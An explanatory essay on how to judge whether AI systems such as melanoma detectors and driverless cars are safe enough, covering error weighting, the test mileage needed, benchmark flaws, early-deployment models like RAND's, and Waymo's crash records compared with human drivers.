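Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well as a detection app with 99.8% accuracy, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

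Suppose doctors and a piece of software each examine the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma. The software makes about half as many mistakes as the doctors but misses twice as many melanomas. We can compare the total harm from their mistakes by counting each missed melanoma first as 10 false alarms, then as 100.

| | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm if a miss counts as 10 | Harm if a miss counts as 100 |
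|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10 | 1,000 | 89.9% | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Software | 20 | 500 | 94.8% | 700 | 2,500 |

The software raises 500 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more cancers, so it is better only if a missed cancer is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The better choice also depends on how common melanoma is among the patients. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have melanoma, the software would, at the same error rates, miss 100 more cases than the doctors and raise about 455 fewer false alarms. The break-even weight falls from 50 to about 4.5. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms should then prefer the software for the general population and the doctors for the clinic.

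Developers can often avoid part of this problem by lowering the software's threshold for flagging cancer, so that it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. If it could then find 90 of the 100 melanomas with fewer than 1,000 false alarms, it would beat the doctors however missed cancers and false alarms were weighted. A fair comparison should therefore cover the whole range of thresholds before anyone argues about how much weight to give a missed cancer.

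Some philosophers object to giving the two errors relative weights, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a developer who reports the errors separately must still decide how many of each to accept.

The records also have to distinguish between types of error. If a driverless car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene and gets four wrong, those four could be needless stops, which are mostly a nuisance, or failures to brake, which could kill someone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs without this detail can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Sorting the errors is hard because when the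 car brakes and nothing happens, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Engineers have to reconstruct that in simulation.

### Setting the threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no single number could work, because a developer has to choose and balance the measures, pick the test data and set the pass mark, and each choice involves judging which harms are acceptable.

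One example is a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. If software replaces the dermatologists, it should have to outperform them. If it only assists the general practitioners, a lower standard may be enough. Its errors have different consequences in the two roles, even though the software and its test score are the same.

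Someone also has to judge how certain the result must be. Suppose the software finds 92% of melanomas in a test, with a plausible range of 88% to 96%, and dermatologists find 90%. The software passes if only its best estimate has to exceed 90%, but fails if the whole range does. Statistical methods can be used to calculate the range, but not to choose between these rules. The lenient rule leaves future patients with the risk that the software is worse than it looked in the test, while the strict one makes them wait for software that may well be better than dermatologists.

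The range may also be wrong for some patients. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers try to give the test data the right proportions of each sex, ethnic group and age. It is hard to match all of these at once. A test set could contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women, and a good overall score would then be weak evidence of how well the system works for them.

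### How many miles it takes

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a perfect record takes a long time to become convincing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate *r* of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If driverless cars had exactly this rate, their chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be:

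e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people, the record must be so long that cars only as safe as people would have just a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Without a death, the requirement would be 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million at 99%.

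It takes far more driving to show that the cars are modestly better. Over 275 million miles, one would expect three deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with cars that are 20% safer, and nobody can tell those rates apart from a handful of deaths. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 10, so a gap of 25 starts to stand out. In general, with a human rate *r*₀ and a lower rate *r*₁ for the cars, the distance needed is:

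n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The gap between the rates is squared, so small improvements take a huge number of miles to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match humans | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
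|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, its successor, passed 200 million miles with no human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is enough driving to judge crashes and injuries, but not to demonstrate a modest reduction in deaths. Deaths may not fall as much as injuries do. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen acknowledges this in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, where he applies a 93% reduction in injury claims to road deaths and concludes that driverless cars could save almost 40,000 American lives a year.

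The human rate is also less certain than the formulas assume. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The US death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the miles needed. A regulator could reduce the miles needed by asking only for evidence that the cars are not much worse than human drivers.

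Evidence from outside the road test can also change how many miles are needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from how confident an assessor already is that the cars are 100 times safer than people, perhaps because a simple, well-understood safety system backs up the learned one. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with 476 million at 10% confidence. The question is then whether the 90% was justified. That is a better subject for engineers to argue about than the mileage, but a company's own assessors could easily get it wrong in the company's favour.

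### What a software update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a claim about reliability only for the software version that drove them, and each new version needs some road testing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* covers an estimated 116 million miles that Waymo cars drove between June 2025 and April 2026, on three software versions. If the versions shared those miles equally, each drove about 39 million, far short of 275 million.

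Starting again from zero after every update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a way to carry over part of the record when a car moves to a new area. If the assessor has reason to believe the car will do no worse there, the old miles increase confidence up to a point, after which more of them hardly help. The method doesn't yet cover changes to the software.

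For an update, the equivalent assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for Waymo's handling of school buses, so a long safe record needs to be accompanied by tests of whatever the update might have broken. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that the same caution applies to new equipment and new areas.

### Test scores that are too high or too low

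Tests on prepared questions are much faster than waiting for rare crashes, and the examiner can repeat them after every update. But the prepared cases are often cleaner than real ones. A melanoma test might use photographs from one kind of device, for example, while clinics use several. A trial in ordinary practice, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, avoids this problem but costs much more.

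Physics offers an example of the strengths and limits of a clean test. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research calculations whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection.

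That is strong evidence of superhuman breadth at calculation, but weaker evidence about physics research, where someone must first find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. The comparison with experts also relies on estimated times, since no group of physicists took the test. The sample of 50 problems is small, so a system with a true error rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this well.

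The researchers at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the model's answer matched the corrected one. A test marked against uncorrected human answers can't show that a system is better than the people who wrote them, because it counts every improvement on their work as a mistake.

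Bad answer keys are common in this field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks. In the three built from published exercises, only four of the 152 apparent failures they examined were the model's fault. One automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit.

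Some of that rise may come from the method. For this benchmark and the three built from exercises, the auditors checked only questions that the model had failed every time and removed the flawed ones, so flawed questions that it had "passed" stayed in. The result for CritPt, a set of research-level problems, is more convincing. Before repairing any questions, the auditors graded GPT-5.6 Sol against answers they had worked out independently, and it scored 83% on the 56 problems they studied. The published score on the full set of 70 was 32%.

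A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions in training, especially if they come from published exercises. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems to reduce this risk, but they can't rule out leaks because some of their experts had used AI tools to solve the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems even without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature. That knowledge would also be useful at work, unlike knowledge of the test answers. For benchmarks that regulators rely on, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies disclose whether anyone has checked for such contamination, and how old and difficult the questions are.

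Weak human opponents also make a system look better than it is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman language understanding lacked adequate support, and urged researchers to train and pay their human participants properly. Such care is still rare, but some recent studies do much better. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time, computing power and coding assistant as the AI, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

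Other benchmarks choose different people. According to *VISTA* (2026), ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compares AI with members of the public who have never played them. The standard to match is a middling number of moves among people who completed each level, so those who gave up don't lower it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant, and its own agent trailed the better of two people on most tasks. This comparison makes increasing sense because people now do much software work with AI assistants. All these choices are defensible if readers know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's.

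Some tasks have no reliable answer key. For these, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that contradict each other. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and a model acting as a judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the record. This method can expose errors in a system that is better than any available examiner, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

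### The average person or a stricter bar

Nielsen argues that AI should only have to beat the average of the people who normally do the task. The best radiologist in the world can't read everyone's scans, and a remote village may have no one to read them. Requiring software to match the best expert, or to be perfect, would then leave patients with worse care than the software could provide. This is a strong argument if the aim is to reduce total harm.

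However, an average does not show who gets hurt. Koopman (2023) asks readers to imagine that driverless cars halve road deaths but that every remaining victim is a pedestrian, or that children crossing the street face ten times the present risk because of a defect the company could fix. Koopman and Widen add that a computer driver's good average should not excuse negligent driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that human drivers are a poor standard, and that crash counts leave out blocked emergency vehicles and extra traffic.

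Nielsen's rule is stricter than it looks if one takes "available" seriously. The alternative to a robotaxi is often a sober professional driver, who is probably safer than average, though for someone leaving a bar it may be driving home drunk. The total harm from robotaxis should therefore be compared with the harm from the mix of trips they replace, which the average driver only roughly represents. Requiring robotaxis to be safer on average would not address the harm to Koopman's pedestrians, which needs to be counted separately and given its own limit.

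Comparing the car with an attentive driver is most useful for judging single incidents. If that driver would have stopped for the school bus, the car has a fault that its maker should fix, however few crashes the fleet has had. Whether the fleet should stay on the road in the meantime depends on how much harm the fault could do and who would be driving instead.

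## The cost of waiting and the cost of deploying too early

Road crashes killed about 108 people a day in the United States in 2024. If driverless cars can prevent some of those deaths, each day of delay means more people die. Releasing a safety device early can also kill people. General Motors introduced airbags in the early 1970s, and some early designs were dangerous to people sitting in the wrong position. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. The researchers work for Waymo and have a reason to favor the comparison, but it is fair. Manufacturers improved airbags using data from real crashes, and early release looks right in hindsight, though nobody in the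 1970s could have known that airbags would save so many more people than they killed.

### The RAND model

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation tried to estimate in advance how much harm would come from delaying driverless cars. They compared allowing sales to the public once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

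The underlying calculation is simple. In essence, road deaths in a given year are:

M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here *M* is the number of miles people travel, *s* is the share of those miles that driverless cars drive, *h* is the death rate per mile with human drivers, and *a* is the rate with driverless cars. The model compares this total with the deaths in a future without driverless cars.

Users of the model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) supply its assumptions, which the model does not predict. The assumptions cover how fast travel would grow without driverless cars, how the safety of human-driven cars changes, when and how widely driverless cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades.

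Kalra and Groves compared the policies under 500 combinations of assumptions. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over 30 years it saved more in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million lives, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Divine reports in *Checking the Odometer on AVs* that the short-term savings were largest when people adopted the cars quickly. The 30-year result is still not certain, because Kalra and Groves chose the range of assumptions behind all 500 combinations.

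RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
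| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to the same article, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up he had co-founded, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither he nor the companies influenced the research. Readers can change the model's main inputs in an online version, which is a better safeguard against bias than RAND's statement.

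### What the result depends on

A simplified version of these two futures shows where the difference comes from. It assumes that human driving would always kill 40,000 people a year, that driverless cars gain share in a straight line until they reach 80%, and that every car on the road receives each improvement. Early introduction then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and late introduction about 430,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing travel, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same.

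Only about 120,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2040. Most are saved later because by 2040 the early cars already do 40% of the driving, while the late ones are just going on sale. Faster learning has little direct effect. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer, instead of 2035, they would save only about 20,000 fewer lives.

Learning matters mostly because it determines how long the wait is. If developers could make the cars 90% safer in five years without selling any, and buyers then adopted them at the faster pace of the late scenario, waiting would save about 860,000 lives, slightly more than early introduction. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that the two policies could save about the same number of lives if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but calls that scenario implausible.

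Events since 2017 have been closer to the implausible case than to either of RAND's scenarios. Americans could not buy a driverless car in 2020. Companies instead put their cars into limited commercial fleets, and Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles equal about one sixteen-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet its cars already crash much less often than human drivers in the same places. This large improvement, at least in ordinary crashes, evidently did not require mass adoption, though it probably did require years of driving on public roads. This supports early deployment on a small scale, a policy RAND did not compare.

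Extra travel could also cancel the benefit of the 10% policy. If driverless cars are 10% safer per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 11% more, about as many people die as before. Koopman raises this problem in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* and prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile. With cars that are 90% safer, people would have to travel ten times as far to cancel the gain.

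The lives-saved figures also leave out the possibility, which Kalra and Groves took seriously, that early crashes turn the public against the cars. Groves told a reporter that the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra concluded that the right threshold for deployment is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

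### A break-even calculation

Suppose human driving causes 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars would replace a tenth of that driving, which accounts for 4,000 of the deaths. Regulators can allow the cars now, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, or wait five years until they are 90% safer.

- *Early cars* save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 during the five years.
- *Later cars* save 3,600 lives a year.

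If early deployment provokes a backlash that keeps the better cars off the road, the delay cancels the early gain in about seven months (2,000 / 3,600 = 0.56 years).

That assumes the early cars never improve during the five years, which is too pessimistic. If they improved steadily from 10% to 90%, they would save an average of 2,000 lives a year, or 10,000 in total. A halt would then have to last nearly three years to cancel the gain.

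Waiting could still lead to a backlash, because the later cars will also kill people, but there would be far fewer deaths to react to. Early cars that are 10% safer would still be involved in 3,600 deaths a year, compared with 400 for the later ones. Those 3,600 victims would be identifiable, while nobody could tell which 400 people the early cars had saved.

The probability of a backlash matters as much as its length. If a halt lasted as long as the one Groves feared, 72,000 more people would die. If early cars never improved, deploying them would be expected to lose more lives than it saved even if it raised the chance of such a halt by only 3 percentage points. With steady improvement, the threshold is about 14 points. So far, backlash has ended the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise, but not the technology. This makes a 20-year halt look less likely than it did in 2017. However,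 nobody has seen how the public would react to a fleet that did a tenth of the country's driving and was involved in thousands of deaths.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers a more radical policy of allowing cars that are slightly *less* safe than human drivers so that they improve sooner. In the example above, cars that were 10% more dangerous would cause 400 extra deaths in a year. The policy would save as many lives as it lost if it brought the 90% version forward by six weeks. The arithmetic seems sound, but the policy requires a government to accept 400 certain deaths now for an uncertain speed-up, and many of the dead would never have chosen to ride in the cars.

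### When a decision can't be undone

So far, everyone in the example knows how safe the cars are. In practice people are unsure, and waiting has extra value because they may learn that the system should not be used at all.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision to build on wild land. Building permanently destroys the wilderness, but an owner who waits can still build next year. If people will know more by then about what the land is worth, an owner who builds now loses the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner indifferent to risk should count this loss when deciding whether to build. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can't recover the cost of a factory should require more than a small expected profit before building it, because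 building gives up the option to wait.

A medical example shows when this reasoning favours delay. Suppose hospitals can install software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. It has a 70% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year and a 30% chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause 120 extra deaths a year. On average, it would prevent 70 − 36 = 34 deaths a year. The hospitals are planning for ten years, and one year is long enough to reveal the flaw. The table gives the expected number of deaths prevented.

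| What reveals the flaw | Can hospitals go back? | Install now | Wait a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of outside research | Yes | 664 | 630 |
| A year of outside research | No | 340 | 630 |
| Only a year of use | Yes | 664 | 594 |
| Only a year of use | No | 340 | 306 |

If hospitals can remove the software later, installing it now prevents an expected 34 deaths in the first year. The 70% chance of nine good years after that adds an expected 630, for a total of 664. If they can't remove it, they prevent an expected 34 deaths a year for ten years, or 340 in total. Waiting is better only when installation is irreversible and hospitals can learn about the flaw without using the software. If they learn nothing while they wait, they lose a year of its expected benefit, even when installation is irreversible.

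### Learning with time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the case that favours waiting. In their model, a new technology raises growth and can spread through every industry, but it may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many industries use the technology.

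An industry should adopt when:

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which the danger would become apparent if it exists, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the loss is the long-run cost of a disaster to an industry that cannot switch back. Each year without signs of danger reduces μ. If μ starts at 30% and the danger would take five years on average to become apparent, μ falls to about 14% after five years without such signs and about 5% after ten.

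The best path is therefore to adopt AI gradually, starting in the industries where misuse would do the least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption speeds up as people become confident. Private firms move too fast because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing each industry's use of AI separately or, where that isn't feasible, by banning its use in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

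They also find that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and the future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. This result depends on damage being proportional to ability. That assumption is reasonable for disinformation, where better writing does more harm, but wrong for a driverless car, which does less harm as it gets better at driving.

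The model is about general-purpose technologies and gives little reason to delay a narrow system that people can easily withdraw. A robotaxi company can park its fleet in a day, so η is close to zero while human drivers are still available. η is higher for software that replaces staff whose skills would fade. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where language models may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

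Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society learns about harm without using the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and asks what follows if only real use reveals the harm. His model has two periods. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption now is worth:

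b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society receives only if no harm has appeared. The total is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus follows from his own payoff.)

For the hospital software, *b* is 100 deaths prevented and *d* is 220, so flawed software causes a net loss of 120 lives. With δ at 0.9, hospitals should install it if the chance of a flaw is below 61%. If they ignored what they would learn from using it, the limit would be 45%. Between those figures, hospitals should adopt software they expect to do more harm than good in its first year, because they can remove it if it is flawed and keep it if it isn't. If adoption is irreversible, the limit for full adoption falls to about 30%, and above that hospitals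 should adopt partially or not at all.

Deployment reveals the failures that ordinary conditions produce, but it can miss those that only an opponent or a freak event would trigger. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Waymo's trouble with school buses was also discovered in use. But years of ordinary use had not exposed KataGo's blind spot. Delaying deployment helps with failures of that kind only if somebody uses the time to look for them.

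Lessons from an early system may also fail to carry over to its successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about when to pause AI development for safety research, models this loss. When capability rises by ΔF, knowledge keeps only a fraction e^(−kΔF) of its value, where *k* measures how quickly it goes out of date. If half the value survives each equal rise in capability, an eighth is left after three. Learning earlier protects more of the development that follows, but the knowledge is more out of date by the time later systems are built. Developers of driverless cars who expect to replace most of their software should therefore expect less from early experience than RAND's argument suggests.

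Fast progress can also be a reason for a buyer to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a limited pilot or do nothing until next year. The firm can't recover the cost of deployment, and the installed system gains only part of any later improvement. If next year's systems are 50% better and the installed one gains a fifth of that, the early buyer ends up with a system only 10% better. Better prospects for AI can therefore make buying it today less attractive, which Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, calls a "waiting paradox." The effect is weaker for systems that receive updates, as robotaxis do, and for uses where waiting means losing a large benefit. For example, a hospital shouldn't put off a life-saving system for a year just because next year's will be easier to install.

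### Remedies between the extremes

*Staged release* means starting in a few places and expanding if the results are good. In the hospital example, suppose that the flaw can be found only through use and that hospitals can't undo the installation. If a tenth of them install the software first and the rest follow only if it works, the expected number of deaths prevented is 601, compared with 340 if it is installed everywhere at once and 306 if hospitals wait. Most of the gain comes from limiting the irreversible mistake to a tenth of the hospitals.

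This assumes that a tenth of the hospitals would reveal the flaw as reliably as all of them. In Gans's model, the chance of discovery is proportional to the amount of use. If the small release has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a flaw, the figure drops from 601 to about 339, which is no better than installing the software everywhere at once. A pilot therefore has to be large enough to reveal the flaw it is meant to catch. It takes relatively little driving to discover that robotaxis block fire engines, but a small fleet could run for years without revealing a slightly raised risk of death. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans supports small experiments as a way to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

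The places where a system is released first also have to resemble those that come next. Tewari makes a similar point about firms. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, and "start small" is incomplete advice unless the lessons transfer to the full system. Waymo's expansion from city to city is a staged release, but a good record in dry Phoenix is weak evidence of how its cars will drive in snow.

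In *a trial beside the existing practice*, the software makes its own decisions but nobody acts on them. A hospital could record which patients the software would have treated first and compare its choices with those of the nurses. During the trial, the software can neither harm nor help patients. Such a trial makes waiting more worthwhile because hospitals can learn about some harms that they would otherwise discover only through use. It can't reveal harms that arise from how people react to the software, such as nurses no longer checking its advice. A hospital that learns nothing new after a few months should end the trial, because the delay keeps patients from any benefit the software could bring.

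*A cap on numbers* limits the damage from a flaw that nobody has found. In the road example, capping driverless cars at 1% of driving instead of 10% reduces the lives saved early on from 400 a year to 40, and the deaths involving driverless cars from 3,600 to 360. Developers probably lose less than nine-tenths of the learning, because they learn more from the first million miles in a city than from the tenth million. A cap is therefore less attractive the more the system outperforms people, because it gives up more of the early benefit.

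Kalra has defended early deployment by comparing driverless cars with new human drivers, whom society allows on the road at a fairly low standard because they need practice. Koopman replies that teenage drivers are a small share of traffic, other drivers make allowances for them, and they mature within a few years. A city in which most cars drove like 18-year-olds could be more dangerous for a long time, even though no single defect would justify a recall. A cap on the number of driverless cars addresses much of this objection by keeping them a small share of traffic until they have matured.

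*Approval that can be withdrawn* has the largest effect in the hospital table, because it makes an irreversible decision reversible and raises the value of installing now from 340 to 664. It also fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, based on their mileage calculations, that regulations would have to adapt. The value reaches 664 only if somebody monitors the results, the regulator is willing to act on them, and the hospital still has nurses who can do the job. If nobody would dare to revoke a permit because the old service has closed, the decision is irreversible even if the law allows revocation. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate advanced AI now, while they are still unsure what it will do, because they may not be able to build that capacity in time if they wait.

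Regulators can also leave the decision to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. In another paper, Gans finds that after-the-fact remedies, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many cases. They give a company a reason to withdraw a bad system before the regulator notices. They work poorly when victims can't trace the harm to its cause or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. For example, a patient whom the triage software ranked too low may never find out.

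A company can withdraw a system from some settings without withdrawing it from all of them. Austin's school district asked Waymo for limits around schools, which would have reduced service only a little and removed much of the risk from one known fault. Taking every car off the road would have removed the rest of that risk, but it would also have put some passengers back into cars with human drivers.

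## Driverless cars: a strong crash record and failures in unusual scenes

Most of the American evidence on driverless cars is about Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly mishandled scenes that most drivers would understand at a glance.

### The insurance institute's study

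Teoh and colleagues, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors, for example, filed its own copy of every report from its subsidiary Cruise. Removing the duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car.

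The 736 incidents that remained were still not comparable with human crashes, because companies had to report almost any contact, while people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents and counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which works against the driverless cars. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those had no human driver.

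Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. The driverless rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
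|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The weak point is that the researchers had to use judgment in interpreting the accounts, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them. But only a large error would change the result. At the human rate, Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 203 crashes. The researchers' count would reach that number only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they set aside as too minor.

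Austin's figure is very uncertain because it comes from two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. The San Francisco figures may understate the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo drove mostly in the city, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, and dense districts tend to have more crashes.

Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They crashed with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but only three times. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because about half the Waymo cars in the sample were empty.

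IIHS president David Harkey accepted that the cars are safer on a limited scale, but warned in the institute's announcement that federal data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so crash rates can be calculated only for companies that volunteer their mileage. The researchers want monthly mileage for each location, one record per crash and no fully redacted crash descriptions. They had to read every description by hand, which took so long that results for 2021 to 2024 appeared in July 2026. By then Waymo had driven more than four times as far again, and it plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, according to a Claims Journal headline.

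### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covered 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 82% both for crashes with any injury and for crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

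Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the regulator and counts them regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage in the same counties, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in comparison with human drivers.

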